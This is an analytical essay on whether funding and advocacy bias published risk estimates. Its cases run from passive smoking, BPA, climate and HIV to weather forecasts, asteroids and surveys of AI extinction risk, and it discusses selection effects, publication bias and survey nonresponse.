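Studies of a product's harms are closer to the subject of risk estimates than studies of a drug's benefits, because a company whose product may be dangerous gains from a low estimate of the danger, while a drug company gains from a high estimate of the benefits. Three well-known comparisons cover passive smoking, mobile phones and bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) examined 59 experiments that exposed people to the radiation phones emit. *Bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2006) defended the pair's 2005 count of 115 animal studies of low doses.

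| What the comparison counted | Industry | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews concluding that passive smoking is not harmful (Barnes and Bero) | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 |
| Phone experiments with at least one significant effect (Huss and colleagues) | 4 of 12 | 9 of 11 |
| Low-dose BPA studies reporting an effect (vom Saal and Hughes) | 0 of 11 | 94 of 104 |

"Industry" in the smoking row means reviews whose authors had ties to tobacco companies. "Others" in the phone row means studies with only public or charitable funding. Another 14 phone studies had mixed funding and 22 didn't name a funder, and more than 70% of each group reported an effect.

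Retellings often exaggerate the passive smoking result. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that authors with tobacco ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless, but 88 is a ratio of odds. 94% of authors with ties reached that conclusion, compared with 13% of those without. The ratio of those shares is about seven, which is still very large for people reviewing the same body of evidence.

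The count can't show whether tobacco companies changed these authors' minds or hired people who already doubted the danger. Sometimes the companies changed the text itself. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traces a review commissioned by the tobacco company Philip Morris. The first draft concluded that smoke in the home after birth was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. After the author met with company executives, the final version cast doubt on that conclusion. Such editing doesn't require unconscious bias, and someone who read only the published review couldn't tell the edited conclusion from an honest opinion.

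The mobile phone studies are harder to interpret because the industry studies and the publicly or charitably funded ones did different experiments. Eight of the 11 publicly or charitably funded studies held the antenna next to the ear, as in a phone call, while only four of the 12 industry studies did. None of the industry studies tested memory or attention. Huss and colleagues adjusted for differences like these one at a time, and the gap in results remained, but there were too few studies to adjust for all of them together.

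Nor is it obvious which group was closer to the truth. A study that measures many outcomes will probably find something by luck. If each of k independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^k.

The typical publicly or charitably funded study reported ten outcomes, which gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The typical industry study reported 17 or 18, which gives about a 59% chance. If phones had no effect, we would still expect about four of the 11 publicly or charitably funded studies and seven of the 12 industry studies to find one. The actual numbers were nine and four, respectively. Outcomes within a study tend to be correlated, so the true false-positive rates are probably lower. The industry results are roughly what we would expect if phones had no effect, but more of the other studies found an effect than chance would explain.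 That could be because phones affect the brain, or because the researchers selectively reported outcomes that showed an effect.

The BPA count also compares different kinds of studies, though it looks the most lopsided. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009), written by the director of some of the disputed studies, defends work that follows official testing guidelines, which uses large groups of animals and established measurements. University researchers more often use small groups and look for new kinds of effect, so they will report more effects, some real and some not. Several years earlier, vom Saal and Hughes had objected that many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen, the hormone that BPA imitates. They also objected to a review, funded by the American Plastics Council,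 that called the evidence for low-dose effects very weak after considering only 19 studies.

Regulators still disagree about BPA. For years the European Food Safety Authority based its limit on two rodent studies by Tyl and colleagues. In 2023 its *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* cut the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit a thousand times higher than the new one, and Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) argued in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* that regulators need criteria for which studies a limit may be based on. The authority moved much closer to those who had accused industry of hiding a danger, but experts without an obvious stake in plastics think it went too far.

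### When a high estimate pays

In all three cases, the company wanted a low risk estimate. Funding can clearly be associated with different findings about risk, but the bias in a funded cause would be upward, and far fewer researchers have looked for that.

Huss and colleagues excluded a study funded by a company that sold devices to shield people from phone radiation, whose sales depended on the danger being real. They also warned that studies funded by public agencies and charities might overestimate the effects if those funders tended to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda.

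Companies with opposing interests have funded research on artificially sweetened drinks. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of whether these drinks help people control their weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry funding. All four reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions. This fits the idea that money can push estimates of a product's drawbacks up as easily as down. But eight industry-funded reviews is a small sample, and a competitor that sells sugar is very different from a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe.

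In *White Hat Bias* (2010), Mark Cope and David Allison looked at bias among people with no product to sell. They defined white hat bias as distortion of information in the service of what people may see as righteous ends. They checked how later papers described two trials that had tried to reduce how many sugary drinks children and teenagers consumed. One trial had found fewer overweight children but no significant difference in average body mass index. The other had found a significant effect only among the heaviest participants, not overall. By Cope and Allison's count, 84% of the papers that cited the first trial and 67% of those that cited the second made the results sound stronger than they were.

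This is selective reporting in the direction that a funded cause would favour. Anyone can check it fairly easily by reading the trials and then the papers that cite them. But Cope and Allison didn't sort the papers by funder, so their count can't show that money was responsible. They suggested righteous zeal and hostility to industry as possible causes. Both had received money from food and drink companies, so readers have some reason to check the count before relying on it.

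### Finding the missing studies

Unpublished studies can leave a trace in the pattern of published results. Suppose a pollutant causes two extra deaths per million people. Twenty research teams with large samples measure this with a standard error of 0.5, and another hundred with small samples measure it with a standard error of 2. If all 120 publish, the estimates from the large studies cluster around two, and those from the small studies scatter widely on both sides of it. On a graph with the estimates on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, the points form an upside-down funnel.

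Now suppose that teams publish only estimates that are significantly above zero, meaning at least 1.96 standard errors above it. Nearly all the large studies pass, since they need an estimate of only about 1. The small studies need 3.9. About 17 of the hundred reach that by luck, and their estimates average 5. The lower left of the funnel is now empty, and the published estimates average 3.4 instead of 2.

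Researchers test for this lopsidedness by fitting a line to the published results,

estimate = β + γ × standard error.

If nobody has hidden any results, small studies should agree with large ones on average, and γ should be about zero. A positive γ suggests that low estimates are missing. β is the estimate a perfectly precise study would give, so it serves as the corrected figure. The method detects selective reporting better than it corrects for it. In this example, γ is about 2, which correctly indicates the problem, but β is only 1.0, half the true value. Using the square of the standard error instead gives a β of 1.8.

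Economists have used tests of this kind on climate research, where critics often allege that funding rewards alarming results. *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2015) covers 809 estimates, from 101 studies, of the monetary damage from one more ton of carbon. Researchers seemed less likely to report an estimate if its margin of error included zero. The evidence for this was stronger in peer-reviewed journals than in unpublished papers. Corrected for this selective reporting, the average was between $0 and $130 per ton, which is too wide a range to help much in setting a tax.

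Reckova and Irsova (2015) did the same for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change*. They examined 48 estimates from 16 studies and concluded that researchers tend to report large values. After correcting for this, their range was 1.4 to 2.3°C.

Climate sensitivity can produce a lopsided funnel without any selective reporting. Many studies calculate it as

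S = F/λ,

where F is the heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 3.7 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. Suppose two teams each measure λ to within 0.2. If one gets 1.85, its estimate of S is 2°C, give or take about 0.2. If the other gets 0.925, its estimate is 4°C, give or take about 0.9. The higher estimate automatically has the larger error, although both teams measured equally well and both published. Together with the small number of studies and the tendency of such corrections to overshoot, this makes the result weak evidence that climate scientists hide low values. Havranek and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their own data and reported that it didn't explain their finding.

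Harlos, Edgell and Hollander (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *No Evidence of Publication Bias in Climate Change Science*. They examined 1,154 experimental results from 120 articles and found no sign in their funnel plots that non-significant results were missing, even among small studies.

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they looked at different things. Harlos and colleagues examined experiments on many separate questions, where "we found no effect" is an acceptable result. The social cost of carbon is a single number that nearly everyone expects to be positive. An economist whose model gives a negative cost, meaning that emissions benefit the world, will probably suspect a mistake and look for it. That is sensible, but an economist whose model is wrong in the other direction gets a high number that looks plausible and publishes it. The average published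 estimate then rises even if everyone is trying to be accurate.

Harlos and colleagues also found selective emphasis within the articles. Effects in the abstracts, the part most readers see, were larger than those in the main text, particularly in prestigious journals. The experiments with unexciting results were published but given less prominence, so someone who read only the abstracts would overestimate the effects.

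None of the three climate papers compared studies by funder. A university economist might leave out a strange result to get published or because they distrust it, and would have the same reasons whoever paid their salary. The papers are therefore evidence that estimates of harm can be biased upward in a field that takes the harm seriously, but not that funding causes the bias.

### What a gap between funders leaves open

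Even a clear difference in results between funders does not necessarily mean that the money changed anyone's judgement, because funders choose whom to support. This process, which Holman and Bruner simulated and which is called industrial selection, could make results differ by funder even if every laboratory reported what it would have reported without the money. Oostrom's design holds the drugs constant but not the researchers who test them, so it does not rule out this explanation.

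Funding could bias a literature by changing researchers' judgement, or because funders select researchers who already share their view. The two are equally bad for a reader who only wants to know how far to trust the published average, but they need different remedies. If money changes researchers' judgement, it might help to have people with no stake in the result check their work. If funders select researchers who already agree with them, each study could pass such a check and the literature as a whole would still favour the funders' view.

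The literature rarely examines donors or advocacy groups except as a baseline for judging industry. Lundh and colleagues compared industry with all other sponsors together. Huss and colleagues grouped public agencies with charities and compared all other funders with that group. Oostrom set aside academic and government motives, reasoning that a wish to find large effects would apply equally to every drug in a trial. If charitable funding raised estimates of harm, a comparison that used charities as the baseline would make industry funding appear to lower them.

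Measuring a donor's influence would require studies of the same danger paid for by at least three kinds of funder: one that gains from a high estimate, one that gains from a low one, and one that gains from neither. For AI, that could mean running the same test of dangerous behaviour on the same model at the company that built it, a charity that warns about AI, and a laboratory that works on something else. A government institute set up to study the dangers of AI would not qualify as the third kind, because its budget also depends on the danger.

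## Estimates in funded causes later checked against measurement

Later, better measurements can sometimes show how accurate an estimate was, which comparing two funders' results cannot. HIV is the best-known case. The Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS) raises money and support for fighting the epidemic and, with the World Health Organization (WHO), publishes the standard count of people infected. UNAIDS's *AIDS epidemic update* (2006) put that count at 39.5 million. A year later UNAIDS cut its figure for 2006 to 32.7 million, and India's from 5.7 million to 2.5 million.

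### Counting HIV in clinics

In countries with large epidemics, the old estimates came mostly from blood tests of pregnant women at antenatal clinics. These women are easy to test but don't represent the whole population. They were more likely than other women to live in cities and to be sexually active, according to KFF Health News' *UNAIDS/WHO Lower Global HIV/AIDS Estimates* (2007). A household survey avoids this problem by testing men and women in a random sample of homes.

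By 2007, 30 countries had done such surveys. According to UNAIDS's *AIDS epidemic update* (2007), the infection rate in households was about 80% of the rate in clinics, in both towns and the countryside. UNAIDS had previously adjusted only rural clinic rates downward. It now adjusted urban clinic rates too, counting a rate of 10% in a country's urban clinics as 8%.

New research also suggested that people survived untreated HIV for a median of 11 years, not nine. In a steady epidemic, the number of people infected is roughly the number of new infections per year times the years of survival. With the longer survival time, about 18% fewer new infections would explain the same number of infected people. Combined with the lower count of infected people, the longer survival time cuts the estimate of new infections by about a third.

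Zarocostas (2007) reported in *WHO and UN slash their estimates of global HIV prevalence* that about half of the global reduction came from India. India had tested more than 100,000 people in a household survey and, according to the research foundation amfAR, had increased its clinic and other monitoring sites from 155 in 1998 to 1,120 in 2006. Household surveys have their own bias because they miss people who are away from home. UNAIDS warned that they are less accurate where HIV is concentrated in small groups, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. India's final estimate of 0.36% of adults was therefore higher than the survey's 0.28%.

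The table gives the percentage of adults with HIV in seven of the 30 countries, in the order they were surveyed. UNAIDS published its 2001 figures in 2002 and its 2005 figures in 2006.

| Country | Household survey | UNAIDS figure for 2001 | UNAIDS figure for 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 1.8 (2003) | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Kenya | 6.7 (2003) | 15.0 | 6.1 |
| Cameroon | 5.5 (2004) | 11.8 | 5.4 |
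| Uganda | 7.1 (2004–5) | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| India | 0.28 (2005–6) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Haiti | 2.2 (2005–6) | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Central African Republic | 6.2 (2006) | 12.9 | 10.7 |

UNAIDS had a 2001 figure for 28 of the 30 countries. In 25 of them it was higher than the survey result, typically about double. It was too low only in Senegal and Uganda, and Mali's matched a survey from the same year. Linch Zhang proposed testing for motivated reasoning by checking which way the errors lean, and these lean heavily upward. But the 25 overestimates are not independent, because most come from the same reliance on clinics. Infection rates had also actually fallen in a few countries, including Kenya and Zimbabwe, between the estimate and the survey.

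The figures for 2005 are more favourable to UNAIDS. Twelve countries had their latest survey in 2004 or earlier, and in all of them the UNAIDS figure for 2005 was within about 11% of the survey. In the five countries with a survey from 2006 or later, the UNAIDS figure was still between 29% and 73% too high. UNAIDS had been correcting its figures country by country as surveys came in, well before the widely reported global revision.

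### The accusation against UNAIDS

In *The AIDS Pandemic* (2007), James Chin, an epidemiologist who had once produced AIDS forecasts for WHO, accused UNAIDS of inflating its figures to dramatise the epidemic and raise money, according to KFF Health News' *Books Accuse UNAIDS of Inflating HIV Prevalence Estimates To Increase Donor Funding*. UNAIDS's *Response to the book The AIDS Pandemic* (11 June 2007) denied that fundraising or politics influenced the data. It said that an international expert group chaired by an Imperial College academic recommended the methods, and that more adjustments were likely. Just over three weeks later, UNAIDS's *2.5 million people living with HIV in India* (2007) announced the lower Indian figure.

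After the global revision in November, Chin said the new number was closer to the truth but still high. His own estimate was 25 million, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.N. Report Reduces AIDS Estimates by Millions* (2007). Paul DeLay, who ran monitoring at UNAIDS, called the idea of exaggeration "absurd" and said rigging the numbers would be technically impossible.

DeLay's reply answers an accusation of fraud, but Chin had made a subtler one in *An Epidemic of Falsehoods*, an article in the conservative magazine The American Spectator. He said that the UN did not falsify figures as such, but that each step of the calculation allowed a range of values and the people doing it almost always chose the high end. The consultant who favoured a medical device in nearly every assumption had done the same thing without noticing. Small overestimates compound into a large error, so four choices that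 are each 5% too high would turn 32.7 million into 39.7 million.

Elizabeth Pisani, an epidemiologist who had worked at UNAIDS for years, gave a similar account to the journalist Priya Shetty. She said UNAIDS never inflated the numbers but cast them in the "worst possible light", for example by counting every death of a person with HIV as an HIV death. Shetty adds that if a pregnant woman with HIV and tuberculosis dies, three campaigns may each count her death. Each figure might be defensible, but a donor who added them would overcount the deaths.

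The clinic data fit an innocent explanation better than Chin's. Researchers used clinics because women were already having blood taken there, and an organisation with no interest in donations would probably have started there too. Money could still have made UNAIDS slower to ask whether the clinic data were misleading. The published record doesn't settle that, because it shows the adjustments UNAIDS made but not those its staff considered and rejected. UNAIDS put Uganda's infection rate too low, which counts against Chin's explanation. But Uganda was also the most celebrated success of AIDS prevention, and success can attract donors too.

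UNAIDS's 2006 estimate of global HIV prevalence was too high, and UNAIDS was too confident in it. Its 2006 report gave a range of 34.1 to 47.1 million and stated that the actual number lay inside it, but the revised figure was below that range. The new range, 30.2 to 35.3 million, overlaps the old one only slightly. aidsmap's *UNAIDS reduces estimate of global HIV prevalence to 33 million* misprinted the lower limit of the 2006 range as 24.5 million, which makes the revised figure look as if it fell within that range.

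UNAIDS publicly corrected its figures, which Pisani called courageous. An agency that cared only about its income would have had reason to dispute the surveys or delay using them. But governments and aid agencies were publishing survey results that anyone could compare with UNAIDS's figures, so the old figures would have become steadily harder to defend.

### What happened to the money

Donor funding for HIV rose after the revision, although it should have fallen if donors gave in proportion to the number of people infected. *Financing the Response to HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2013), by the American health policy organisation KFF working with UNAIDS, reports that donor governments paid out $4.9 billion in 2007, $7.7 billion in both 2008 and 2009, $6.9 billion in 2010, and $7.9 billion in 2012.

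Much of the 2008 money had probably been committed before the revision, so donors' later decisions are a better test. In July 2008, eight months after the revision, the US Congress authorised $48 billion over five years for work abroad on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, more than three times the $15 billion for the original five-year programme. Peter Piot, who led UNAIDS at the time of the revision, told Shetty that HIV funding for India also rose after its estimate fell.

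In the Associated Press story *Lancet: Sharp drop in maternal deaths worldwide*, Cheng (2010) says instead that donors began to rethink their commitments after the revision. Funding did later plateau, but KFF (2013) notes that development aid in general levelled off in the same way, so the financial crisis is a likelier cause. Nobody knows how much donors would have given if the estimate had stayed at 40 million, but cutting it by a sixth did no visible damage to the budget. If UNAIDS staff believed that a lower figure would ruin them, they were wrong, although a mistaken belief could bias an estimate as much as a true one.

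### Deaths in childbirth

In April 2010 the medical journal *The Lancet* published an estimate that 342,900 women had died from pregnancy or childbirth in 2008, down from 526,300 in 1980. Most experts had assumed the toll was still about half a million a year. Christopher Murray and colleagues at the University of Washington produced the estimate with money from the Gates Foundation.

The journal's editor, Richard Horton, then said that advocates for women's health had pressed him to delay the paper until September, when several fundraising meetings would be over. He told Cheng that campaigners thought a lower figure would weaken their message. That same week, an alliance of maternal health organisations hosted by WHO promoted a report that put the toll at 350,000 to 500,000 and said the work needed $20 billion a year.

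The story rests almost entirely on the word of Horton, who named nobody. Monica Potts called the claim "seemingly uncorroborated" in *The American Prospect*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Maternal Mortality Mix-Up* (2010) notes that the *New York Times* put the accusation near the top of its article but found nobody to back it up. *Maternal Mortality Mix-Up* also found that Cheng had attributed the rival report to a group headed by the UN, when it came from an advocacy group called Countdown to 2015. Cheng wrote in the opening that the rival figure had stayed at about 500,000, though this was only the top of its range. Flavia Bustreo, who directed the alliance, denied any part in the pressure and welcomed the new estimate as "hope at last".

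The uncertainty in the paper's estimates was also a legitimate reason to want more time. According to Horton, its reviewers had often worried about the margins of error. Few of the countries where most of these women die keep complete death records, so Murray's team had to estimate the missing figures with a statistical model.

In September 2010, the month until which the advocates had reportedly wanted to delay Murray's paper, WHO, UNICEF, the UN Population Fund and the World Bank published their own estimate of 358,000 maternal deaths in 2008, only 4% above Murray's figure. Both teams used models and shared much of their data, so their agreement doesn't prove that either was right. But the UN agencies dropped their earlier estimate of half a million within five months of Murray's paper, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were protecting a high number.

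If Horton's account is accurate, some advocates tried and failed to control when a lower estimate appeared. That would be attempted selective reporting, but it would not be evidence of how anyone had arrived at the older figure.

### A 20% chance of rain

The figures for HIV infections and maternal deaths are still estimates even after the revisions. Rain forecasts are much easier to check, because a forecaster gives a probability every day and then it rains or it doesn't. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, attracts viewers with its forecasts and has a commercial interest in what they think of it.

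*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked the channel's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained 5.5% of those times. Its same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but rain fell 18% of the time. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

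Raising a probability from 5.5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.3. That is a larger shift than in any of the experiments that assigned people a side, even though the forecasters learned within hours whether they were right.

Later data, from November 2008 to October 2010, show a similar problem at the low end. The table *What's the chance of rain*, based on work by Bickel, Eric Floehr and Kim, shows how often it rained in the north-eastern United States after each of the Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts.

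| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained, April–September | How often it rained, October–March |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 30% | 31% | 19% |
| 40% | 52% | 37% |
| 50% | 59% | 45% |
| 60% | 73% | 51% |
| 70% | 87% | 77% |
| 80% | 90% | 78% |
| 90% | 91% | 86% |
| 100% | 96% | 90% |

The popular explanation is commercial. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes a 2012 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that people don't mind when a forecast of rain turns out wrong, but curse the forecaster if unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that an unbiased forecast would get the company into trouble. In a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib, Silver adds that the bias gets worse the more a forecast is aimed at consumers.

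Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose, suspected that the software was the cause. Forecasters changed a description such as "partly cloudy" rather than the probability itself, and a program then adjusted the numbers as little as it could to match. Since any chance below 30% counted as dry, the program seems to have treated all such chances as nearly the same. That could produce a 20% forecast when 5% was warranted, even if no one was considering how viewers would react. Both explanations could be true, since the company would have had more reason to fix the program if viewers had complained about carrying umbrellas they didn't need.

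Forecasts also aren't always biased toward rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined nearly 13 million forecasts and found that the Weather Channel underestimated the chance of rain on average at three to seven days ahead. In the summer half of the table above, it rained more often than forecast at every probability from 30% to 90%. The public National Weather Service, which doesn't depend on viewers for its income, underestimated the chance of rain at every lead time tested. Part of that underestimate comes from the study's method, because the service usually doesn't display a chance below 20% and the researchers counted each blank as zero.

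The company deliberately distorted its forecasts in one way. It avoided giving a 50% chance of rain because it thought people would take that as an admission of ignorance. In most places 50% is more than twice the usual chance of rain, so it is quite an informative forecast.

### Estimates that were too mild

If funding rewards alarm in climate science, as critics allege, past projections should have been too high. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, compared earlier projections with what had happened and argued that the bias was mostly toward underestimates. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, projected that sea level would rise a little under 2 millimetres a year after 1990. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006.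 Arctic sea ice also shrank much faster than models had predicted.

Brysse and colleagues blame the norms of science for low estimates. Researchers admire restraint and distrust emotion, so a dramatic result has to meet a higher standard of evidence than other results. When the IPCC projected sea levels in 2007, it left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because nobody could yet model them well. The omission was scientifically cautious, but it made the projected danger smaller. Sceptics paid by fossil fuel companies were also waiting for any exaggeration, which gave researchers another reason for caution.

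The evidence from Brysse and colleagues is a collection of examples, and they acknowledge that some projections were too high. Projections of global temperature, the most important ones, show little bias either way. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 of these, published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 were consistent with the warming that followed, after allowing for actual emissions and other influences. Some economists think they have detected selective reporting in individual papers, which could coexist with cautious official summaries.

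### Counting asteroids

Astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids depend on governments taking the danger seriously, yet their surveys have mostly lowered estimates of it. In the 1990s NASA estimated that between 1,000 and 2,000 asteroids wider than a kilometre, large enough to cause a global disaster, came near the Earth's orbit. Mainzer and colleagues (2011) used an infrared space telescope to put the number at 981. By then astronomers had found more than 90% of them, and none of those found was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. NASA also lowered its estimate for asteroids between 100 metres and a kilometre wide, from about 35,000 to about 20,000.

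The estimated probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth also tends to fall, often after rising first. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike in 2032 at 3.1%, then lowered it almost to zero within a week. Honest estimates should follow this pattern. At first the asteroid's possible paths cover a huge region of space that includes the Earth. As observations narrow the region, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the probability rises until the Earth falls outside the region. If the estimates are sound, about three in a hundred asteroids given a probability like this will hit.

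Several centres calculate these orbits from public observations, so an astronomer who exaggerated would soon be caught. The incentive to exaggerate is also weaker than it looks, because a survey succeeds by finding asteroids whether or not they are dangerous. The field has not run out of work, either. In 2005, with the search for the largest asteroids well under way, Congress told NASA to look for asteroids as small as 140 metres across. After one about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, some researchers argued that objects tens of metres across hit the Earth several times as often as had been estimated from telescope surveys.

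### Which estimates get checked

None of these cases was picked at random. People remember the HIV revision because the error was large and the accusation was sensational, and Brysse and colleagues looked for projections that had been too mild. Estimates that turn out to be roughly right get little attention. Nobody seems to have listed funded causes, recorded the estimates made for each at a given date, and later checked how many were too high.

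Such a study wouldn't need to be very large. If estimates are too high half the time without inflation and 70% of the time with it, about 47 causes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Explaining the result would be harder, because the optimizer's curse means that estimates in causes that attract money will tend to be too high even if nobody inflated them. A fair study would therefore also need estimates of problems that looked just as bad at the time but never attracted much funding.

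It would also leave out the catastrophes at the centre of the dispute. About 45 Weather Channel forecasts of 20% would be enough to show that the true rate was 5.5%, but forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because it can happen only once. Forecasters can be scored on smaller questions about AI, but predicting next year's models takes a different skill from predicting extinction. Asteroids are an exception among threats to civilisation, because astronomers can count them before one hits.

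## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

People with very different amounts to gain from a high estimate have answered similar questions about the risk of human extinction. Those who earn their living from AI risk give much higher estimates than those who don't, as would be expected if funding raises estimates. The gap could also arise because people who already think the risk is high are more likely to work on it, so the size of the gap and the wording of the questions matter.

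In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees how likely humans were to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

AI researchers in general give lower figures. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has surveyed them four times since 2016. She ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 1,580 researchers took part. Their median probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

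Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, give even lower risk estimates. In 2022 they took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament alongside experts on AI and other dangers.

| Group | Event | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 10% |
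| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The summit's 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' figure, but part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and counted futures in which people survive but lose control. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If takeover accounts for the summit's whole 25%, his guess would imply about a 6% chance of extinction. That is twice the tournament experts' figure instead of eight times, but still 16 times the superforecasters'.

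### What selection alone would produce

The 2024 survey can be used to estimate how far selection could explain the summit's figures. Portfolio reports that 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If everyone who gave at least 10% went to work on AI safety and nobody else did, about half of them would have given at least 25%, so their median would be about 25%, the same as at the summit.

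The mean comes out close as well. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the survey's lower quartile as 1%, so the researchers who answered below 10% must have averaged somewhere between 0.5% and 5.4%. Write l for that average and m for the average of the recruits. Since the overall mean was 18.2% on the pooled questions,

0.51 × m + 0.49 × l = 18.2%,

which puts m between 30% and 35%. The summit's mean was 34%.

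The match is this close partly by luck, since the questions differ, the surveys were 14 months apart, and only a small fraction of the researchers who see a risk of 10% have joined the field. But the leaders of AI safety could give a median of 25% even if none of them had raised an estimate since joining. The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite. One critic complained that they had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by central figures, and then polled them.

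Some of the leaders' other answers are hard to explain as fundraising. They leaned slightly toward devoting a smaller share of the field's resources to the danger of misaligned AI takeover, and technical safety research ranked tenth of 14 areas when they chose which most needed a lot more. In their memos, they mostly agreed that the field was short of talent, not funding. But the highest-ranked areas, such as advocacy and policy, belong to the same cause, so the leaders weren't arguing for a smaller field.

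People who are only interested in the subject can give even higher figures. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of Grace's question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their average answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. Presumably, few of their incomes depended on the answer. The comparison is rough because their question added a condition about AI developing "unimpeded", and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

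### Who answers a survey

Critics of Grace's surveys object to both who answers them and who runs them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the 2023 round to effective altruism and reported critics' view that speculation about the far future distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

For the 2024 round, Grace and her colleagues invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied. If worried researchers were keener to reply than the rest, the survey overstates how many of them there are. The effect is simple to calculate. If worried people are R times as likely to reply, then

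odds of worry among those who reply = R × odds of worry among everyone invited.

About 40% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. In a discussion reproduced in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought the true share would be about 20% if R is three. For the 2024 survey, the same assumption reduces the share from 51% to 26%. Even after that large correction, a quarter of AI researchers would still see at least a 10% chance of disaster. About 760 people in the survey gave 10% or more. They were nearly 4% of everyone invited, which is the minimum for the true share, and it could be that low only if every worried researcher had replied.

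Grace defended her survey methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, mostly with data from the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's. A salary or a wish to promote the cause seems unlikely to have affected the answers of people who had barely considered the subject.

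Some sceptics probably refuse to take part on principle. In 2024 Grace let people who declined the survey explain why. Only 12 did, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected such research to have. If a sixth of all non-respondents were sceptics of this kind, and the others resembled the people who replied, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 43%.

A more serious problem is that people who have hardly thought about a risk may write 5% to mean "unlikely". Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the usual question. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only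 once, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures than those who haven't. The second reply is weaker, because those who have thought a lot about the subject are partly a self-selected group.

Grace says she has little reason to please donors, because money for this work has been easy to find. But it may be easy to find because donors like the topic, and nobody knows whether it would stay easy if the median came out at 0.1%. She also says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose, which is a good answer to an accusation of rigging. Grace has kept the questions almost the same since 2016, so she can't have adjusted them to get a more alarming trend. Any influence would have to be in the original choice of questions, such as the decision to count disempowerment along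 with extinction.

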